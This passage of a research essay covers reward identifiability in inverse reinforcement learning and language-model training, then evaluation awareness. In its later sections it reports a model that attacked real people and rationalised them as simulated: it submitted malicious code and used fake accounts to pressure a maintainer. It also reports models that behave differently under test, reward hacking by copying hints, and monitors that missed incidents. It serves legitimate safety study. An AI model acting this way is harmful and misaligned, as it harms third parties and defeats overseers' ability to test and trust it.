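With a discount factor of 0.89, the inferred reward produces exactly the observed policy, because the potentials cancel. With the operator's real factor of 0.9 they don't cancel, and every week that ends at the satellite's own slot leaves a surplus of $0.01 \times 200 = 2$. This exceeds the true penalty of 1.39, so the inferred reward gives a net bonus of 0.61 for being there. Anyone using it to plan for the operator would keep the satellite at its own slot permanently, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. The distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum.

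A better estimate of the discount factor wouldn't remove the problem. If the observer had assumed 0.899, a guess of 2,000 would have had the same effect, and nothing in the behaviour limits how large the guess can be.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that such mistakes are common. An observer who prefers moderate rewards would not guess 200, but the operator's reward might not be moderate. Restricting the form of the reward can also help. If the reward depends only on where the satellite is at the start of the week, the same policy implies that being near the neighbour is worth 1.54 more with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.56 more with 0.89. A 1% error in the discount factor then causes an error of only about 1% in the reward.

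The result is still a problem for anyone studying trained agents. Skalse and Abate note that developers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a given policy.

They prove a similar theorem about errors in the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks that 1% of burns fail. A reward of 99 for each failed burn and −1 for each successful one then averages zero, so adding it to the inferred reward seems to change nothing. If 2% actually fail, the addition is worth 1 per burn on average. The observer could multiply both rewards by a million and still fit the behaviour.

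A small error in the observed policy can, in the worst case, reverse the inferred reward under any continuous behavioural model. This result is less worrying because the proof relies on almost indifferent agents, for which a slight change in action probabilities can reverse the apparent preference. Skalse and Abate expect such agents to be rare, and suggest considering only rewards above some minimum size.

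### Agents that do not discount exponentially

Discounting by a constant factor per step is called *exponential*. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to *hyperbolic*, in which a reward $t$ steps away has a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive number $k$. This weight falls by a smaller proportion with each step, so a person's preference between two plans can reverse as time passes. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

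Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With $k = 1$, the full plan is worth joining for:

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1 .$$

Once the person has joined, exercise is the next step and the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is now better.

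The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this reversal. A *resolute* agent joins and exercises as planned. A *naive* agent joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change of mind and never joins. All three have the same reward and discount functions, so an observer who knows both functions still can't predict the behaviour without knowing which kind of agent the person is.

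An observer who wrongly assumes that the naive agent behaves optimally and discounts exponentially may reach the strange conclusion that buying a membership is not a cost to the agent. Under that assumption, if going home is worth the same before and after joining, nothing else would explain why the agent buys a membership and never uses it.

Using the right discount function and the right kind of agent prevents this mistake but still doesn't determine the reward. For noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can shift the value of each state freely, as with the softmax agent. They also prove a result for noisy versions of all three kinds, in environments where every run must end and the agent's choices affect where it goes. For any reward function, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has different best policies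 under exponential discounting, unless the discount factor equals the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step away (0.5 in the gym example). With any other factor, an observer with a perfect record of what the person does still can't be sure what they would do if their preferences stayed consistent over time.

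## Language models: recovering the reward used in training

Researchers can check an inferred reward for a language model by choosing a reward, training the model on it, inferring a reward from the model's outputs, and comparing the two. They can't do this for a satellite operator, because they don't choose the operator's reward.

These experiments usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to score the preferred ones higher, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses. Many of the experiments use an existing classifier in place of the reward model.

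### Text as a series of actions

A language model writes one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, so the observer knows the environment exactly. If the model is openly available, the observer can also read off the probability of every possible next token without estimating it from samples, which leaves only the reward unknown.

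A softmax agent's policy leaves one value undetermined for every state, and here every unfinished text is a state. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) likewise finds that the reward for each token is unique only up to potential shaping. A deadline helped with the two-state agent because that agent could be in the same state with different numbers of moves left. It doesn't help here because a given ten-token text can occur only at the tenth step.

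If the observer adds up the rewards for all the tokens in a response without discounting, the free values cancel. The total for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then $\lambda \ln \pi(y|x) + v(x)$, so a complete policy determines the total reward of every response except for one unknown number per prompt, which is added to all of that prompt's responses. Most reconstruction studies assign a single reward to the whole response anyway.

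RLHF changes the formula slightly. Training starts from an existing baseline model $\pi_0$ and usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from it. If training reaches the best possible trade-off, the trained model $\pi_E$ satisfies

$$R(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + c(x).$$

Suppose a polite reply and an insulting one each had a probability of 2% before training, and training raised the first to 8% and cut the second to 0.1%. The polite reply's reward must then be higher by $\beta(\ln 4 - \ln 0.05)$, or about $4.4\beta$. Because $c(x)$ is unknown, the observer can't compare the rewards of replies to different prompts. This doesn't matter as long as the model can't influence which prompts it receives, just as the grid-world agent couldn't influence the wind.

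### Too many texts for a table

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens, too many to list a reward for each. Researchers therefore assume a simpler form for the reward, often $R(y) = w \cdot h(y)$, where $h(y)$ is a list of numbers that an existing network computes from the text $y$ and $w$ is a list of unknown weights.

Any count of unknowns and data then applies only to the weights $w$. If $h$ contains 512 numbers, 512 exact and independent reward differences would determine $w$, but they would not show that the training reward had this form. Two texts with the same $h$ get the same reward whatever the weights are. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) fits its reward to a small set of response features, so that reward can't capture differences between responses that the features leave out.

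The observer also sees only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that changing the reward for actions an agent never takes leaves its behaviour the same. Several of the experiments below exclude the least likely tokens at each step when generating text, so the model never produces most of the $10^{94}$ possible texts. The rewards inferred for those texts come entirely from the assumed form of the reward function.

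### An early reconstruction

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt with two small Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. The known reward came from a toxicity classifier and was higher for less toxic text. After RLHF, they fitted a linear reward that had to score non-toxic sentences above toxic ones by a margin. They fitted it on 1,500 sentences from a collection of online comments and tested it on 500 others. The recovered reward classified 84% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

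These figures measure agreement with human toxicity labels, not with the known reward. The examples were also already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, which supplied much of the answer. RLHF had cut the larger model's rate of toxic outputs only from 23.65% to 22.16%, so the model's behaviour contained little evidence about the reward. Yet its recovered reward was more accurate than the smaller model's. After another RLHF run, which barely changed the smaller model, the examples mixed toxic and non-toxic text, and accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

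The known and recovered rewards could differ widely on individual sentences. Deleting an insult from one sentence raised the known reward from 1.28 to 4.13 but raised the reward recovered from the smaller model only from 1.37 to 1.39.

Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the 60 reward models from their 60 rounds of fitting. Eight classified sentences about equally well but assigned different rewards. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. This is weaker evidence of ambiguity than it seems, because all eight came from a single run and some of the differences may be only an added constant.

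### Learning from failures

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to learn more from the same kind of data. They collected pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the baseline, and assumed that the trained model's response should score higher. Their method, failure-aware IRL, focuses on *failures*, the pairs that the inferred reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally.

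Let $d_i$ be the difference between the feature lists of the two responses in pair $i$. Ordinary IRL with a margin requires $w \cdot d_i \ge M$ for every pair, where $M$ is the margin the researchers choose. Failure-aware IRL requires a larger margin, $M_{\text{fail}}$, for the failures. According to the paper's theorem, the larger margin shrinks the set of compatible rewards.

If some reward satisfies all the constraints to begin with, the set does shrink, but only because the researchers have raised the margin, and the method adds no data. With one weight and one pair for which $d = 1$, a margin of 1 allows any weight of at least 1, and raising it to 2 excludes the weights between 1 and 2. All of these weights rank every pair of texts the same way, so the excluded ones differ from the others only in scale.

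This holds for any number of weights. If $w$ satisfies all the ordinary constraints, then $w$ multiplied by $M_{\text{fail}}/M$ satisfies the stricter ones and ranks texts in the same order. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any ordering of texts that the ordinary constraints allow. The larger margin could rule some out if the size of the weights were also limited, but the data wouldn't guarantee that the true reward's ordering was among those left.

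A second version of the theorem covers softmax choices. It replaces the margin with a penalty of $\ln(1+e^{-\Delta/\tau})$ for each pair, where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's lead and $\tau$ is a temperature, and considers all the weights that keep the total penalty below a threshold. Counting failures twice leaves fewer such weights, but counting every pair twice would too. The method can also lower $\tau$ for failures, but the proof for this relies on the false claim that a lower temperature always increases the penalty. If a pair is in the right order, a lower temperature reduces its penalty. With $\Delta = 1$, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the penalty from 0.31 to 0.13.

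The experiments used a toxicity classifier as the known reward and 20,000 pairs for each of several small models. The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. AUC is the probability that an inferred reward scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The distance compares the inferred and known rewards after removing differences of scale and shift, and ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (exact opposites).

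| Method | AUC | Distance from known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, ordinary | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Softmax, ordinary | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Margin, failures found using toxicity labels | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Softmax, failures found using toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Margin, failures found from the inferred scores | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Softmax, failures found from the inferred scores | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

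The method in the last row is the best classifier but matches the known reward worse than either ordinary method. (The paper's text says that the version without labels has the smallest distance, but its table shows otherwise.) The two methods that improved on the ordinary ones in both columns relied on toxicity labels, which do not come from the model's behaviour.

Most of these experiments measure predictive accuracy or closeness to the known reward. Variation between repeated runs is more direct evidence about whether the inferred reward is unique. Patel and colleagues report that their method reduces this variation, but in the table the distances vary more for all four failure-aware versions than for the ordinary methods.

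With the total number of pairs fixed, the distance fell as more of the pairs contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one. When such pairs were scarce, failure-aware IRL did no better than the ordinary methods, and sometimes slightly worse. Its rewards were still useful for training. Models trained on them gave toxic outputs about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the known reward.

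### Comparing a model with its baseline

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the formula for $R(x,y)$ directly in *IR³*. They show a network one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, and train it to pick out the trained model's response. The best possible scores for this task equal the logarithm of $\pi_E/\pi_0$ plus a constant for each prompt. They prove that perfect data would determine the scores up to that constant. An observer who treats the scores as the training reward must also assume that training reached the optimum.

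Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using five known reward models, 50,000 comparisons and three repetitions. The rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and both gave the higher score to the same response in 84–88% of pairs. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 chose the new models' responses over the original models' 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

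Training directly on the pairs, without a separate reward, reproduced the behaviour slightly better, but a separate reward lets researchers examine its components. In a model that had learned to earn reward by writing too much, Beigi and colleagues found 22 features linked to habits such as restating points and adding needless caveats. To find them, they needed a small set of responses already known to exploit the reward.

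### More data and different starting points

Beigi and colleagues also varied the amount of data. The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 comparisons to 0.84 with 10,000, 0.87 with 25,000 and 0.89 with 50,000, then stayed at 0.89 with 100,000. A network twice as large didn't help either, so more data of the same kind probably wouldn't close the remaining gap.

The correlation hardly changed when they repeated the fit, but the repetitions may have found different rewards. Two rewards that each correlate at 0.89 with the known reward could have a correlation as low as 0.58 with each other. To test uniqueness, researchers need to compare the repeated fits directly, preferably on texts unlike those used for fitting.

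Bou and colleagues address uniqueness more directly by inferring a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best set. They measure its spread by the logarithm of its volume. For a model with a billion parameters, this fell from −196 after one round of fitting to −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many rewards still fit. The difference can matter in practice. Training a model on the first round's reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic language by having almost no content, while rewards from later rounds produced fluent text.

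The reduction in spread is smaller than it looks. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal representation, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell by only about 16%. The calculation also treats the weights as independent, which can hide ambiguity. If two features always rise and fall together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, but the calculation can still give a small spread for each one.

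Reward models, which learn from human comparisons, provide clearer evidence that the starting point matters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships. More training data narrowed the gap but did not always close it. A developer had earlier trained one reward model from each family on the same comparisons. When these two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love".

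### What has the observer recovered?

A recovered reward might be the reward developers used in training, a reward that merely reproduces the model's outputs, or an objective the model pursues. These are easy to confuse in reconstruction studies. Beigi and colleagues say they need only a reward that explains how the model changed, not the exact training reward.

A reward that reproduces the outputs almost always exists. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, the formula for $R(x,y)$ can describe any language model as a reward-trained version of any other. They calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model, using a version of the formula that gives little weight to words neither model would say. For the same question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" almost last. But Meta did not make Llama by training Gemma on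 this reward, so finding a reward that fits is not evidence that anyone used it.

Even when developers did use a reward, the reward inferred from the outputs may differ from it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the reward program checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint received the same reward as solving the task. At the start, 30% of responses were correct and 30% copied the hint. If training had ended at the solution that the formula assumes, both shares would have grown by the same factor. Instead, correct answers became rarer while the average reward rose. An observer applying the formula to these outputs would wrongly conclude that copying received a higher reward than solving.

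Even perfect knowledge of the training reward would not settle what the model is trying to do, because one model could get full marks in the digit task by applying the rules and another by copying the hint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes experiments that trained two checkpoints, saved at different stages of the same model's development, on identical outputs with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint improved more on average, and its results varied more. What a model learns therefore depends on what it was like before training as well as on the reward.

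A model may also have no stable objective, or it may behave well because doing so serves some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues that the conditions under which one could identify a goal from behaviour, such as perfect generalisation to new environments, are unlikely to hold for language models. In its experiments, GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

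An observer could add a small reward for collecting keys and predict these mistakes better. But the mistakes may instead come from a false belief about the task, if the model learned from other texts that keys are usually worth collecting. The researchers therefore also examined the model's internal activity. From it they could decode a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves, both of which an observer who saw only the moves it made would have had to guess.

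## An AI system that can tell when it is being tested

All the counts so far depend on the assumption that watching something doesn't change what it does. Ceres followed the same orbit whether or not Piazzi was observing it. An AI system may behave differently when it is watched, because the text a language model reads before it acts may contain clues that it is being tested. If its behaviour depends on those clues, testers learn only how it behaves in tests.

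A satellite operator can create the same problem deliberately by disguising an approach as routine, but a model can create it without intending to deceive if tests differ from ordinary use in ways that change its behaviour. Moving the agent to a new environment can distinguish between two rewards that produced the same policy, but this doesn't help if every new environment also looks like a test.

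### Hypotheses that no test can separate

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a question of identifiability. The unknown is a hypothesis $\theta$, for example that the system has a certain reward function, which specifies how the system acts in every possible interaction. An evaluation $E$ can produce only a finite set of interactions. During each one, the system may pick up a clue $z$, such as the style of a prompt.

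The system is *evaluation-aware* if the clue carries information about the evaluation and the system's action probabilities depend on the clue. This definition covers a model that hides its aims from testers, but also one that has only come to depend on a certain prompt format. Two hypotheses are *indistinguishable* under $E$ if they give every possible test record the same probability. A hypothesis is verifiable, or identifiable, if no other hypothesis is indistinguishable from it.

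The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester sees behaviour only in the finite set of test interactions.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on the clue.
3. At least two hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, lead to the same behaviour throughout the test and different behaviour elsewhere.

To see why no test can then separate $\theta$ from $\theta'$, take a complete record $h$ of messages and replies. Let $T(h)$ be the probability that the tester sends those messages, given the replies so far at each step. Let $p(z)$ be the probability that the test contains the clue $z$, and let $S_\theta(h,z)$ be the probability that the system, having seen that clue, gives those replies to those messages. The probability of the whole record is then

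$$P_\theta(h) = T(h)\sum_z p(z)\,S_\theta(h,z).$$

Only the last factor depends on the hypothesis. By assumption, it is the same for $\theta$ and $\theta'$ in every interaction and with every clue the test can produce. Every record therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no method of scoring the records can distinguish the two hypotheses.

### What awareness of the test adds

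Every step of the proof still holds if the clue $z$ is removed from the formula, so the theorem is about finite testing. Santos-Grueiro says that such pairs of hypotheses exist because testing is finite. The third assumption also comes close to stating the conclusion.

The same reasoning implies that nobody has ever verified an orbit, because a planet that obeys Newton's law until some future date and then reverses direction would fit every sighting so far. Astronomers ignore this possibility because Newton's law excludes it, which leaves only six unknown numbers for the sightings to determine. No comparable law restricts what a language model does outside its tests, so the second and third assumptions are much more plausible for a model than for a planet.

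Test awareness matters more when the tester is only trying to estimate how often the system misbehaves, which may be possible without identifying its goal. If 3,000 tests are a random sample of ordinary use and the system passes them all, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 uses, whatever its goal is. But if the system can tell tests from ordinary use, the tests are no longer a representative sample, and the estimate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

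Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated grid in which an agent has to get past lava. In the tests, guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent takes the safe path everywhere, while another takes it only where guardrails are dense and otherwise tries a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In layouts where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also shows, with a small language model, that such conditional behaviour is possible in practice, though not that ordinary training tends to produce it.

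A second result limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can diverge. Let $V$ be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action, and let $I$ be the information that everything the system sees gives it about which setting it is in (the mutual information, in natural-log units). Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

Suppose tests and uses are equally common, and the best possible guesser, seeing what the system sees, could identify each correctly 55% of the time. Then $I$ is about 0.005 and $V$ is at most about 0.1, so a system that never attacks anyone in tests could attack in at most about one use in ten. To bring that limit down to one in a thousand, the guesser's accuracy would have to be no better than about 50.05%. The bound is encouraging because it doesn't depend on the system's goal, but it is useful for rare and serious failures only if the tests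 are almost perfectly realistic.

### Replaying an attack with different facts

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

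*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". When UK AISI first reported the incident in August, it could not say to what extent the model had believed the situation was a fictional test.

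Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the scenario with different facts. On long tasks, a model's record of its own work grows too long, so the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, so the replays could not harm anyone. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added evidence, from none to all 16 pieces, and separately asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

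With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its attack rate did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

These results weaken the most innocent explanation, that the model attacked because it lacked information about the maintainer. If that were the cause, supplying the information should have changed its behaviour as well as its answers. The results also make it less likely that misleading words in the model's own notes were the cause, since the researchers had removed them. The model wasn't just ignoring the summary either, because the explicit prohibition usually stopped it.

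Several explanations are still possible, but Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning", in which the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested.

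One-sided errors could also come from a strong prior expectation. A model that has encountered many simulated exercises might interpret almost anything as part of one. That would explain the bad arguments, but it would not so easily explain why the model attacked in situations where, when asked, it said a real person would be harmed. Another possibility is that safety training affects answers to direct questions more than behaviour on long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues say they would need detailed information about the training to test this.

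The replays also have an unavoidable weakness because they were simulations. If a model reasoned that its target was simulated, it was wrong in July but right in the replay. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised simulations so often. They think the problem is too small to undermine their main findings about Mythos 5.

### When newer models remark on the test

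Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, measuring how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
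| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their stated reasons suggest they would behave differently if attacking were easier. The three-state agent was ambiguous in the same way, because it always went to state 3 and so never showed how it ranked the other two states.

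Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also remarked far more often that they might be in a test of whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Better training and better recognition of tests would both produce the drop in attacks, but they imply very different behaviour outside tests. The institute could not determine how much of the drop came from each. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on the question.

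The test may overstate the danger if a model recognises that its targets are simulated and therefore attacks more than it would in reality, or understate it if the model recognises a test of its alignment and attacks less. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses from its tools were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret.

But a model's mention of a simulation is not enough reason to dismiss its attack. Mythos 5 called real people simulated, and OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic contained signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. Good behaviour by a model that says it is in a test deserves less weight, since the model may be behaving well because it thinks it is being tested.

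### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An overall judgement about risk has to combine this kind of evidence with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses general misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on context. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company thinks. The report rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

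METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

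Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Examples missing from the public version of the report made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

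An argument from limited capability has the advantage that nobody has to identify the model's goal. The intent score for satellites similarly measured what a manoeuvre made possible instead of what the operator wanted. But testers also have to measure capability, and a model that recognises a test might do worse than it can. Anthropic's report gives a separate argument that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely. Even if that is right, limited capability is reassuring only until models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

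### More varied and realistic tests

Varied tests enlarge the set of interactions that testers have seen, and realistic tests reduce the information $I$ in the bound above. Realism seems more useful against evaluation awareness, because a thousand varied tests may still share a feature that ordinary use lacks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setting that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data.

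This approach assumes that a model has no better way of recognising tests than the ones researchers have checked. A model that fails to identify a test when asked may still respond to some regularity in it, and this would count as awareness, since the definition requires only that behaviour depend on a clue. Researchers also have to repeat the check for each new model. UK AISI advises caution about its own tests of several Claude models, because awareness is increasing and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. Some situations, such as an opportunity to seize control of a company's computers, are hard to stage convincingly.

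### Observation in ordinary use

Monitoring a system in ordinary use avoids the need for tests that imitate ordinary use. If a million randomly chosen uses contain no serious failure, the rate of serious failure for uses of that kind is probably below about 3 in a million. This assumes future uses will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for rare opportunities the system may not have had yet. Relying on monitoring also means that some failures will be discovered only after they have done harm.

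Observers must also be able to find the failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Most of the difficulty was knowing where to look. These were the company's own tests and training records, which should be easier to search than the activity of millions of users.

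A monitor can also miss the problem even when it examines the right transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in one of those incidents, its monitor would probably have raised no alarm about Mythos 5, since the faulty arguments in the transcript made what the model did look acceptable. Observing a system in use therefore requires a monitor that checks the model's explanations against the facts.

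### Evidence from inside the model

The institute's investigation relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which shows more than their actions do. But the model under investigation produces that reasoning, which may not reflect what determines its behaviour. Researchers can also measure activity inside the network directly.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the February 2026 study of GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world, compares the two kinds of evidence. For the behavioural evidence, the researchers compared the model's moves with the best possible moves on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's behaviour seemed to depend on the task rather than the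 particular layout. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model collected it 67% of the time.

*Probes*, small classifiers that make predictions from the network's activity, decoded the rough map and the planned moves. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. The network's activity contained more information about the map and about plans several moves long before the model reasoned in writing, and more about the next move alone afterwards.

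This helps distinguish a false belief from a different aim, which was hard to do with the useless keys. If the model turns left when the goal is on the right, and a probe shows that its internal map puts the goal on the left, a mistaken map is a better explanation than a different aim.

The method requires more assumptions when used to find hidden goals. The researchers could train their probes because they knew the true map, and they had told the model where to go. Nobody has comparable labelled examples of models' hidden goals. A probe may also detect information that the network contains but doesn't use. And a probe that works in tests may fail elsewhere, so the theorem applies to readings taken only in tests, just as it does to behaviour. Santos-Grueiro adds that nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature reflects lasting alignment rather than behaviour specific to tests.

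Even so, internal evidence has an advantage that astronomers never had. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same in a test as in use, and they determine how likely the model is to give any particular response to any text. Someone who fully understood them would know the model's whole policy, including what it does when it finds no sign of a test. They would still need a behavioural model to infer a goal from that policy.
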